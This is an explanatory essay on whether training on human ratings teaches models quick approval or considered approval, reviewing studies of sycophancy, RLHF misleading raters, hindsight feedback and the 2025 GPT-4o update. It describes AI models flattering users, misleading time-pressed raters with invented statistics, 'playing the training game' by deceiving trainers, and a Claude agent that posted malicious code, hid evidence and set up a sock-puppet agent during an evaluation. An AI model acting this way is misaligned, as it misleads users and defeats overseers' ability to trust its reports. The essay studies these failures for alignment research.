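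Giving people arguments before they judge comes closer to reflection. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) gave people arguments that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote for and against answers to test questions, and found that these swayed their ratings of how plausible the answers were. A rating given after hearing one side draws on more reasoning than a snap judgment, but the same person might rate the answer differently after hearing both.

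### Ratings from people who acted on the advice

People who follow a model's advice eventually learn something that a quick rating leaves out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They studied what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation leads a person to form false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really his own, or act against his values. The first risk is high when a chatbot confirms a delusion, the second when it tells a user whether he is a good person, and the third when it writes his breakup messages for him.

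The researchers studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant exchanges, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. On a test set, over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, the two could still have disagreed often.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic's summary of the work gives rates of roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each type. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some type of distortion.

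The researchers examined how people rated such conversations in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, all of which users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three types. Where the text suggested that the harm had actually happened, people who seemed to have acted against their values, or to have taken on value judgments that weren't theirs, gave a lower share of thumbs-up than average, but those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a higher share.

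The first group's low ratings are weak evidence that users came to disapprove, on reflection, of advice they had first liked. Sharma and colleagues identified harmful actions partly by users' expressions of regret, such as "you made me do stupid things." Conversations containing such complaints were always likely to get fewer thumbs-up, which is how the researchers explain the low ratings. Someone who followed the advice and was glad of it wouldn't count as a case, so the data don't show how often people who take such advice come to regret it.

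The study also didn't compare an earlier rating with a later one from the same person. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, and the researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they would miss anyone who regretted a decision and never came back to say so. In the December sample, they found signs of harmful action in 0.018% of conversations and of adopted false beliefs in 0.048%, figures they think are probably too low. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Regret can also come from bad luck. A man may send his ex-wife a sensible message, get a cruel reply and wish he had never written it, but still approve of the advice on reflection.

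Some of the people who adopted false beliefs ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of those beliefs, and most showed no regret. Like Cotra's investors who never learn about the Ponzi scheme, they still didn't have the facts after they had acted.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass these preferences on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose among them. This didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. That result is better than the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone would suggest, but the grader that labeled the answers was noisy and the prompts weren't typical of real use.

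### What people say they value

Another way to approximate considered approval is to ask people what they want without showing them a particular answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared such statements with ratings for 1,396 PRISM participants. Before chatting, each had said how important it was that an AI's answers be factual, safe, creative and so on. The study checked whether people who said they cared more about a quality gave more credit to answers that had it.

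Participants' ratings did not at first seem to match their stated priorities. The researchers measured each quality from the text of the answers, and on average a person's stated priorities made almost no difference to how much credit they gave for it. Length, which the survey did not mention, mattered most. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, after allowing for other features and for which model wrote it. Phrases that expressed caution did not raise scores, although participants had rated safety at 80 out of 100 on average.

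Much of the apparent mismatch came from crude measurement. For example, the researchers estimated how informative an answer was by counting its numbers and capitalized words. When they instead used other participants' opinions of which *models* were factual, safe or creative, they found that people who said they cared about a quality gave higher ratings to models that others saw as strong on it. The link held after the researchers adjusted for each model's general reputation for quality, and it disappeared when they deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities. So the ratings contain some trace of what people say they value, though it is hard to find in the wording of single answers.

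The preference for length is harder to interpret. Participants saw longer answers as more factual, which would be a systematic rater error if the extra words were padding. But the models had instructions to stay under 50 words, and at that length a longer answer may well be more informative. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of accuracy to show which explanation is right. The survey answers aren't considered judgments either, since people gave them by moving sliders before they had seen any replies.

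Specific complaints predicted later ratings better than general priorities did. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones, and people who had asked for longer answers gave more. Using automatic rules, the researchers found requests for shorter answers from only 7% of participants, but these rules missed most indirect requests.

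## Why training might or might not select considered approval

Ratings partly match people's considered judgments and differ from them in regular ways. A model trained on ratings could learn only the considered judgments, or it could also learn the differences, which would fit the ratings better. Training might still select considered approval if it is easier to learn by enough to outweigh the worse fit, and much of the disagreement over the hypothesis is about whether this is the case.

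### A rating in three parts

We can write the rating that a person gives answer $y$ as

$$R(y) = C(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon ,$$

where $C(y)$ is his considered approval, $B(y)$ is systematic error, and $\varepsilon$ is noise, which averages zero and takes a fresh value each time. The retiree gave the cheerful yes a quick approval of 0.9 and a considered approval of 0.3, so its systematic error is +0.6. For the balanced comparison and the annuity advice, the error is −0.2.

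With enough ratings the noise averages out, but the error of 0.6 on the cheerful yes remains. A reward model that fits those ratings as closely as possible will therefore learn $C + B$, which is quick approval without the noise. A model that learned $C$ alone would predict the ratings less accurately.

A learner that fit every detail of its data would also fit the noise, and would then predict new ratings badly. Good learners leave some misfit when removing it would take a much more complicated rule. So to judge whether training would select considered approval, we need to know how much accounting for a given rater error improves the fit, and how complicated that error is to describe.

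### What an error is worth in bits

A statistical method called minimum description length puts fit and complexity on one scale. Imagine sending someone the raters' picks in as few bits as possible. You first send a rule for predicting the picks, and then the picks themselves, in a code where an outcome to which the rule gave probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. The best rule is the one with the shortest total:

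$$L(\text{rule}) + L(\text{picks given the rule}).$$

Suppose there are 100,000 comparisons, and a rule based on considered approval predicts that the better answer wins each one with probability 70%. The rule is right except in 5% of the comparisons, where the worse answer sounds more confident and the better one wins only 60% of the time. On those 5,000 comparisons the rule pays, on average,

$$-0.6 \log_2 0.7 - 0.4 \log_2 0.3 \approx 1.0035 \text{ bits}$$

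each, slightly more than it would pay by calling every one a coin toss. A rule that allows for confidence predicts 60% and pays 0.9710 bits. The difference is about 0.0326 bits per comparison, or 163 bits over all 5,000.

An extra clause about confidence is therefore worth adding if it takes fewer than 163 bits, about 20 characters of plain text. It could be much shorter, because a language model that has read a great deal already represents how confident a passage sounds, and the clause only has to point to that feature. Picking one feature out of a million takes about 20 bits, and giving the size of its effect might take another 10. At 30 bits, the error is well worth learning. If no feature marked the affected comparisons, the rule would have to list which 5,000 of the 100,000 they were. That would take about 28,600 bits, so it would be better to leave them out of the rule.

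More data makes the problem worse, because the saving grows with the number of comparisons while the clause stays the same length. The saving is under 2 bits with 1,000 comparisons and passes 30 bits at about 18,400, fewer than the 33,000 prompts from which OpenAI collected comparisons for InstructGPT. When the errors are larger, fewer comparisons are needed to offset the clause. On considered approval, the retiree's cheerful yes should beat the balanced comparison 27% of the time, but with quick ratings it wins 60% of the time. Allowing for an error that large saves 0.34 bits per comparison, so about 90 comparisons like this one would offset a 30-bit clause.

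So far the calculation has charged nothing for the rule about considered approval itself. With $n$ comparisons, a fraction $f$ of them affected by error, and a saving of $d$ bits on each, considered approval gives the shorter total only if

$$L(\text{quick approval}) - L(\text{considered approval}) > n f d .$$

Training selects considered approval only if describing what people would conclude on reflection takes fewer bits than describing what they click, by enough to make up for the clicks that don't match those conclusions. If describing the clicks takes fewer bits, training selects quick approval even when the data contain no errors.

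Real training doesn't count bits. It starts from particular weights, adjusts them in small steps and stops at some point, so the numbers are a rough guide to which errors a reward model will pick up. The language model then trains against that reward model, and this second stage can magnify an error. Under the objective with the drift penalty $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies the starting odds between two answers by

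$$e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta} = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the strengths are the retiree's quick approval (0.9 for the cheerful yes and 0.6 for the balanced comparison) and $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the yes over the comparison by $(0.9/0.6)^{10}$, or about 58. A starting model that gave the comparison ten times as often as the yes would, after training, give the yes almost six times as often as the comparison. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the same model would still give the comparison far more often. Lighter training changes the starting model less, which helps considered approval if that model already tends to give answers people would approve of on reflection.

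### What the starting model brings

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, including many examples of people changing their minds. Reviewers retract their praise, judges reverse themselves, and people write to advice columns about things they wish they had known. To predict such text well, a model needs some representation of what a person would think after learning more. If the model already has that representation, later training only has to make it the model's goal, so considered approval may be easy to learn as a goal.

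*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a general account of how this might work. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training, including RLHF, selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the product behaves. Each training example shifts the Assistant toward the sort of character who would give that answer. This would explain why training a model to slip security holes into code can make it express a wish to harm people. It would also explain why the effect disappears if the prompts openly request insecure code, since writing it on request doesn't suggest a malicious character.

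Marks and colleagues also give a reason to expect training to reuse an existing character. Adjusting a character the model can already simulate is a simple way to fit the training examples. Evolution similarly adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands, because modifying a structure is easier than growing a new one.

The careful adviser, who wants his client to be glad of the advice later, and the flatterer are both familiar characters. Suppose, as a simplification, that each rewarded answer multiplies the odds of the flatterer over the adviser by how many times likelier the flatterer was to give it. Answers that both would give equally often don't change the odds. If 5 answers in every 100 are twice as likely to come from the flatterer, they multiply the odds in his favor by $2^5$, or 32. Another 5 rewarded answers that tell an unwelcome truth, and are twice as likely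 to come from the adviser, would cancel this out. The outcome therefore depends on the few examples where the two characters differ. Users gave a thumbs-up to disempowering conversations, which suggests that some of those examples favor the flatterer. A third character, careful on most subjects and flattering on a few, might fit the data best.

The persona account does not separate considered approval from goodness either, because the books also contain advisers who would recommend the annuity whatever the retiree came to think of it.

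*What Values May an AI Learn?*, an introductory essay on alignment, makes the opposing case about simplicity. It describes an imagined chatbot with a separate component, the critic, that learns to predict reward from the chatbot's internal processing. The critic could value honesty by comparing the text with what the chatbot believes, or value telling people what they already think by comparing the text with what the chatbot takes the user to believe. The comparisons are about equally complex, but the second predicts reward better because users sometimes mark down true statements. The essay then considers what the human would like if he knew all the consequences, which is close to considered approval. According to the essay, this is more complex than predicting whether he will like the text, and it predicts reward less well.

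If that is right, considered approval is at a disadvantage on both sides of the inequality. But the essay's critic is trained from scratch, with no human-like starting point. The essay says that starting from human reasoning probably does a lot to make current language models mostly nice, but that this may matter less as developers do more reinforcement learning.

Marks and colleagues similarly worry that heavier training could teach a model goals that don't belong to any character it simulates. In one of their examples, training for user engagement produces a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention, although none of the characters has that goal. A mechanism that switched characters to suit each rater would likewise optimize for quick approval, even if every character were sincere. Still, they write that they did not find that the persona account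 became a weaker guide to behavior during 2025, when developers substantially scaled up this training.

### One idea to explain many ratings

Another argument for considered approval is that it can explain ratings on very different subjects. One person marks down a fund recommendation that hides the fees, another marks down a recipe that leaves out the oven temperature, and both would approve of an answer that gave them what they needed. Rating errors have less in common: raters may overvalue confidence in medicine, length in history and agreement in politics, and a rule that reproduced these errors would need a separate clause for each. Training may never add a clause for an infrequent error, because the clause would barely improve the rule's fit to the ratings.

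But "whatever this person will click" is also a single goal that explains all the ratings, including the mistaken ones. A model that can predict people well doesn't need a separate rule for each mistake, because its representation of the person already includes them.

Using many kinds of rater helps to the extent that the model can't tell who is rating. Suppose one group picks the better answer 80% of the time and another, equally large, picks it 60% of the time. If nothing in the prompt shows which group a rater belongs to, the model can do no better than predict the average, 70%. If the prompt does show it, predicting each group separately lowers the model's average loss by about 0.035 bits per comparison, slightly more than in the example about confidence. In the *Appendices* to her 2022 essay, Cotra expects a capable model to pick up such cues about a rater's knowledge and politics. She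 also points out that flattery works on nearly everybody, so diversity would do little to cancel it. A training set full of odd situations could backfire, because a model that works out how to get reward in each situation would do better in it than one that follows simple habits of decency.

### Ratings that change later

So far each rating has been final. Developers can also reward an answer at once with their best guess and revise the score when they learn more. Suppose they look again at a fraction $q$ of the retiree's ratings, chosen at random, and replace his quick approval with his considered approval. The cheerful yes then has an expected final score of $0.9 - 0.6q$, and the balanced comparison has $0.6 + 0.2q$. The comparison comes out ahead once

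$$0.6 + 0.2q > 0.9 - 0.6q , \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > 0.375 .$$

Reviewing more than three in eight ratings is expensive, but harsher penalties can make up for fewer reviews. If developers review only 5% of the ratings, the comparison still has the higher average score as long as a cheerful yes scores below −4.9 when reviewed.

Reviewing answers later and revising their rewards pushes a model toward considered approval, but only if the model can't predict which answers will be reviewed. If developers mostly review large accounts, a model can give those customers the balanced comparison and everyone else the cheerful yes. Cotra argues in the *Appendices* that revising rewards would teach a model to avoid bad actions when people could plausibly go back and penalize them, and that the model would come to aim for the final reward on record after all revisions. A schemer might also care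 about that record, since a high reward could help models like it persist.

The final record and considered approval differ most in cases that nobody ever reviews, as with the Ponzi scheme that no customer discovers. If reviews are random, a model would give the same answers in training whether it aimed at the final record or at considered approval. The reviews can therefore make considered approval a good strategy without making it the model's learned goal.

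### The training game

Cotra's essay describes a highly capable model that understands how it is trained, including the psychology of the people who rate it. In her account, such a model would get more reward by making its behavior look as desirable as possible than by being straightforwardly honest and obedient. It would knowingly disregard what its trainers intended whenever that would increase its reward. She calls this playing the training game. As an example, she imagines the Catholic Church training the model in the 1400s. If the model worked out that the Earth goes around the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding or softening this than for saying so.

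An obvious remedy is to hire better raters. In the *Appendices*, Cotra describes an extreme version in which sixth graders judge how honest the model is with third graders, ninth graders judge how honest it is with sixth graders, and so on. After many rounds, the model might learn that somebody better informed will always be checking. But the designers would eventually run out of better-informed people, and the model would know it. It could then always act as if its raters were the most informed and thoughtful people the designers could plausibly employ.

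Cotra counts this as a failure, because even the brightest scholars of the medieval Church would have been wrong about the Sun. It looks better if the goal is considered approval. A model that always answers as if well-informed people with plenty of time were judging it would give the retiree the balanced comparison, even when he is in a hurry. Better raters could move the target partway from quick approval toward considered approval, but not to goodness. However, a model playing the training game has a high rating from those experts as its goal, so it would mislead them if that earned a higher rating than satisfying them.

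Developers could also tell the model to act as a very wise person would after long thought. Cotra expects a model that is playing the training game to act the way ordinary people *think* such a person would. The retiree might still get the cheerful yes, with a quotation from Marcus Aurelius added to make it sound wise.

According to Cotra, honesty can at best tie with the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could tell that deceiving people would earn it more reward ($nfd$ is zero, in the earlier notation). Simplicity would then determine which of the two training selects. Cotra suspects it would still be the training game, but she leaves the argument for another time.

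Cotra considers several reasons why training might produce honesty anyway. Lying may be harder than telling the truth, because a liar has to keep track of two versions of the world. She thinks this might be enough to produce honesty if honesty earned almost as much reward as deception, but she expects it to earn significantly less. A model might also learn early in training that deception gets caught, and remain averse to it even after it could get away with it, just as most people who learned not to steal as children don't look for chances to steal as adults. Cotra doubts that such an aversion would survive large and consistent rewards for deception. She also thinks a pretrained model may be less impressionable than a child, since it may already have read a good deal about reinforcement learning.

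These replies depend on how large the rewards for deception are and how hard developers train, and abstract argument can't settle either question. They also depend on the model understanding its situation. In 2022 Cotra wrote that the models of the time lacked the creativity and awareness to play the training game. But in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, said that AI systems can become aware that someone is testing them, and that they already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for (reported by Gibbs, 2026, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

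Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports from the same lectures that models are learning to game their grading. Christiano's example was a Claude agent in an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. The agent posted malicious code to complete a challenge, hid the evidence from the software's maintainer, and set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request. The maintainer would hardly have approved of this on reflection. But this was a technical task, and a model could cheat at such tasks and still give the retiree careful advice, especially if its motives are a patchwork.

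In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarizes an interview with Christiano. According to the summary, fixing the ways models cheat and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

### Simulating a better-informed rater

The training game assumes a model that seeks reward. A model could also reproduce raters' mistakes just by learning to predict raters. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the security camera will show, and a second component, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge.

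The reporter could learn to be a direct translator, which states the AI's conclusions about the vault in human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Both fit the simple training cases equally well unless the people labeling them make a mistake, in which case the human simulator fits better because it makes the same mistake.

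Christiano and colleagues then try to improve the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person might think of. A human operator tampers with the camera through flaw 9 and labels the result himself, while an observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong, but it can fix this by simulating an observer who checks all hundred flaws. If AI assistants teach the labelers new science, the reporter can simulate an observer who has learned that too.

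The report treats each of these simulators as a failure because the AI might one day tamper with the camera using physics that none of the simulated observers would understand. The same sequence looks more encouraging when applied to approval. The simulator of a casual observer corresponds to quick approval, and the simulator of an observer who checks every flaw with expert help corresponds to considered approval. The direct translator comes closest to goodness, at least on questions of fact. So better labels can move a model from predicting a hasty rater toward predicting a reflective one, even if the model doesn't care about reward.

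How strongly training favors simulating people depends partly on how complex the simulation is. Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complexity, reasoning that a human simulator has to contain a whole model of a person, while a translator only needs a mapping from the AI's concepts to human ones. But that mapping grows as the AI's model of the world grows, while the model of the person stays the same size. In a large enough AI, simulating people could be the simpler option, which would lower the chance of training selecting goodness more than the chance of it selecting considered approval.

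Another option is to penalize computation, but this could work against considered approval. Simulating an evening of the retiree's thoughts presumably takes more computation than simulating his click, so the penalty would favor predicting the click. However, the model might not have to simulate the whole evening. The retiree's wife can probably guess what he will decide without following every step of his thinking, and a model that has read about many such decisions might be able to as well.

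### Selection, and what a model starts with

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model combines reward and starting tendencies in one framework. A motive gains influence over an AI's behavior if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. To see how well a motive does, we trace the effects of those actions through training, for instance from an answer to its score, and from its score to the AI's behavior after release. A motive can do well by aiming at reward, or at something else that tends to rise along with reward for the same reasons.

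Considered approval usually rises along with reward. But on the retiree's question, a model that aims at considered approval gets 0.3 less reward for choosing the balanced comparison over the cheerful yes. If 2% of prompts are like his, the average loss is only 0.006 per prompt. Because the loss always comes on the same kind of prompt, however, training can respond by teaching the model to flatter people about their savings without changing its other behavior.

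In this framework, the motive an AI ends up with depends on both how well that motive scores in training and the AI's starting tendencies, much as an updated probability depends on both the evidence and the prior. The best-scoring motive therefore isn't automatically selected. Many current models seem to finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some of the cheats that would have been rewarded, and training can't reinforce what a model never does. This is less reassuring about flattery than about exotic cheating, because a model that produces many answers to each prompt will eventually produce a flattering one.

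Besides using ratings, developers select among models by testing them before release, and they may change a model's training if they dislike the results. In one kind of test, they truthfully offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A model that seeks reward should accept, while one that aims at considered approval should decline if the people it serves would object on reflection. Tests like this favor considered approval, but they equally favor a model that declines because it wants to be released. And if developers keep adjusting the training until the model passes, it may learn only how to pass the test.

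The calculation in bits can't account for another possibility. Rewarding an answer that people would reject on reflection might change the model's beliefs and leave its target alone. A model that aims at considered approval could conclude from the ratings that retirees still like a cheerful yes after thinking it over. It would then give the same answers as a flatterer, but unlike a flatterer, it should change its advice if someone shows it what retirees say after an evening studying the figures.

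Mallen has since stressed that the AI's reflection on its own motives is not the only thing the framework leaves out. Much of what people want comes from culture, which evolution didn't directly select, and Mallen expects the same to become true of AI systems once they can stay coherent for long enough. Better memory, continued learning and communication between copies would let motives change after release. A model that left training with a slight lean toward considered approval could then lose or strengthen that lean through notes its copies leave for one another.

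## What trained models do when quick and considered approval conflict

An experiment could show what a model learns from quick ratings, which arguments about simplicity and selection can't settle. Researchers would train a model only on quick ratings, collect considered ratings without training on them, and find the questions on which the two kinds of rating favor different answers. The model's conflict score is the share of these questions on which it picks the answer favored by the considered ratings over the one favored by the quick ratings. The score should be near 0 if the model aims at quick approval and near 1 if it aims at considered approval.

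### What a fair test requires

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the conflict score, because a model can be more accurate than its raters and still repeat most of their mistakes. Suppose quick and considered ratings agree on 800 of 1,000 pairs of answers and conflict on the other 200. One model picks the considered favorite in all 800 pairs where the ratings agree and in 50 of the conflicts. Another picks it in 760 of the pairs where they agree and in 90 of the conflicts. Both models match considered judgment 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the quick raters, but the first picks the quick favorite in 75% of the conflicts and the second in 55%.

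The conflicts also have to come from systematic rater error. Suppose each quick rater has a 30% chance of picking the worse answer, whatever the question. A model that predicts the most common pick would get every pair that a single rater got wrong right, for a conflict score of 1, even though it has learned only quick approval with the noise averaged out. To avoid this, researchers need several quick ratings of each pair and should count only the pairs that most quick raters get wrong.

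The model also needs enough knowledge to give the considered answer. If it has never seen the fund's fees, its cheerful yes to the retiree may be a guess and is weak evidence about the goal it learned.

The considered ratings should ideally come from the same people who gave the quick ones. Experts could replace them, but they may disagree with each other. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.087 among mental-health experts who rated how well AI answers handled boundaries. Roughly, this means that less than 9% of the variation in their ratings came from differences between the answers. The experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. The average of such ratings may not match any expert's judgment.

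The test can rule out quick approval as the goal a model learned, but even a perfect score would be consistent with either considered approval or goodness as the goal. Each existing experiment carries out only part of the test.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check models' work from before and after RLHF. On QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it, and 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The correct answers came from three to five people who read without a time limit, so they are a reasonable substitute for considered judgment. On APPS, a set of programming problems, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. A program counted as correct if it passed a full set of tests, 34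 on average.

After training, people approved of the models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the setup, but the output was hardly more often correct. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY (from 41.0% to 65.1%) and 18.3 points on APPS (from 29.6% to 47.9%), a relative increase of about 60% on each.

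The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On QuALITY, one model backed a wrong answer with invented statistics, and a rater wrote that the numbers had convinced him. On APPS, the trained model wrote programs that were hard to read, so raters relied on a few simple tests of their own. One program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones.

The false positive rate measures how often people in a hurry mistake the model's wrong answers for correct ones. It isn't a conflict score, because it counts only cases in which the model was already wrong and leaves out how often the model chose a more convincing answer over a correct one.

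The training signal didn't come from the three-minute ratings either. Wen and colleagues trained one QUALITY model with a reward model fitted to judgments from people with no time limit, and another with a reward model fitted to users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. For APPS, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because their raters usually checked programs in a similarly simple way.

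Later work has weakened the QuALITY result considerably. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll inspected the experiment's code and reported their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the ICLR conference's blog. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right. The language model was given only the opening of the passage, which GPT-4o judged insufficient to determine the answer for about 86% to 88% of the questions. The model therefore could not have given the considered answer to most questions, whatever its target. In reruns, it gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

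Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the language model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original setup it had stayed near 50%, the accuracy of random guessing. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the reward went up.

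This result slightly favors considered approval. Chatbot Arena users often spend only about a minute on a comparison, yet a reward model trained on their picks pushed the language model toward answers that careful readers endorse. But much of that gain may come from questions that a quick reader would also judge correctly. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the part with human raters, so the 28% of answers that were still wrong might have become more persuasive. They also accept that training on users' feedback can teach a model to manipulate those users.

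The original team replied in the LessWrong discussion *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They defended hiding the passage from the reward model by saying that real raters have no time to check long articles. That seems a fair description of many raters, but it doesn't explain why the language model should be unable to read the passage. The team's only defense of that choice was that training software commonly cuts long inputs.

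The APPS result has been challenged less, mostly because nobody has rerun the experiment. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but the size of the increase is uncertain because there were only ten raters.

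### Rating advice before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the conflict test. The researchers trained chatbots to give advice on shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each conversation, the chatbot could see a table describing three options, and the user could learn about most features only by asking. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three has it. If the chatbot says one does, he will be pleased until he gets the television home and finds that it doesn't.

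The experiment compared two kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, a simulated user talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, and compared the conversation with another one straight away. With hindsight feedback, the user made the comparison after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as whether the television met the user's requirement. The simulation didn't depend on what the chatbot had promised, so the chatbot couldn't improve its rating by making the user too optimistic. One large model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated both the user and the outcomes.

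Liang and colleagues tested both kinds of feedback with two training methods, PPO and DPO. PPO is a form of the reinforcement learning described earlier, while DPO adjusts the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. They scored the user's result as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that didn't meet the requirement. The score for a suitable purchase was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a user who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable option was $400 scored 0.8.

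With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell, dropping below zero in the shopping setting. With hindsight feedback, both rose. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of two chatbots trained by DPO. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret.

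| Feedback in training | Rating at once (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Purchase score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The top row bears on the hypothesis. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback had the facts, and it could have served people's later judgment by reporting them. People rated it well at first, but the same people later lowered their rating by more than a point. If the chatbot had learned from quick ratings to seek considered approval, its later rating should have stayed high.

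This is evidence against the hypothesis, but the hypothesis was likely to fail in this setting. Users couldn't check what the chatbot told them, so false reassurance could earn high ratings in a large share of the conversations. By the earlier calculation in bits, training should favor considered approval only when conflicts are rare or take many bits to describe, and "say that it has the feature" takes very few. The experiment doesn't show what a model would learn if immediate feedback misled it in, say, one conversation in a hundred. The chatbots were also small, at 7 or 8 billion parameters, and learned from a simulated user's ratings.

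The bottom row shows that hindsight feedback works. Models can learn considered approval from ratings that already include the outcome, but a model that aims at whatever rating it will receive would do equally well, since under hindsight feedback a false promise about 8K resolution gets a bad rating in training. To show that a model infers considered approval from quick ratings, researchers would have to train it on quick ratings and find that it does well on the later ones. The top row reports that comparison, and the model did badly.

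Hindsight training carried over to other tasks. On TruthfulQA, HaluEval and TrustLLM, three sets of tests that cover truthfulness and related traits, chatbots trained with hindsight feedback only on shopping did better than both the starting model and the chatbots trained with immediate feedback. On TrustLLM's tests for made-up facts, the starting model averaged 0.44, compared with 0.43 after immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight feedback. On a measure of sycophancy where lower is better, the starting model scored 0.685, compared with 0.700 after immediate feedback and 0.667 after hindsight feedback.

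These differences are modest, and the tests measure things like truthfulness instead of considered approval. Still, the differences suggest a cheaper way for developers to encourage considered approval as a goal, by collecting considered ratings on subjects where outcomes arrive quickly and hoping the effect spreads to other subjects. It is less clear whether the effect would spread from televisions to annuities, where the outcome takes thirty years. Liang and colleagues published the final version in *Findings of ACL*, a computational linguistics series, in July 2026.

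### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A similar conflict arose in ChatGPT, which by OpenAI's count had 500 million weekly users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update on April 28.

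The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The retiree example can illustrate how changes combine to produce this effect. If the reward is a weighted average of his quick and considered approval, the cheerful yes scores higher than the balanced comparison once quick approval has more than 62.5% of the weight. If that weight starts at 50% and two changes each add 10 percentage points, either change alone leaves the balanced comparison ahead, but both together put the cheerful yes ahead.

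Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' ratings, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

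The episode is an imperfect test of the hypothesis because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published results for each change. The testers also were not the users, and nobody asked the users who had liked the update what they thought of it a month later. But the episode shows that a leading model, trained on several kinds of feedback, moved toward quick approval when its developers gave quick ratings more influence. If the earlier version had firmly learned considered approval as its target, giving quick ratings more influence should not have changed its behavior so much. More likely, its good behavior depended on the balance between the reward signals.

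### Small models as raters

Considered ratings are expensive, and nobody can be sure they are right. Some researchers avoid both problems by replacing the human rater with a small language model, whose mistakes are easy to identify. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct labels for a task. The small model, or supervisor, then labeled new examples, with mistakes, and a much stronger model, the student, trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. The performance gap recovered measures how far the student got:

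$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{supervisor's accuracy}} .$$

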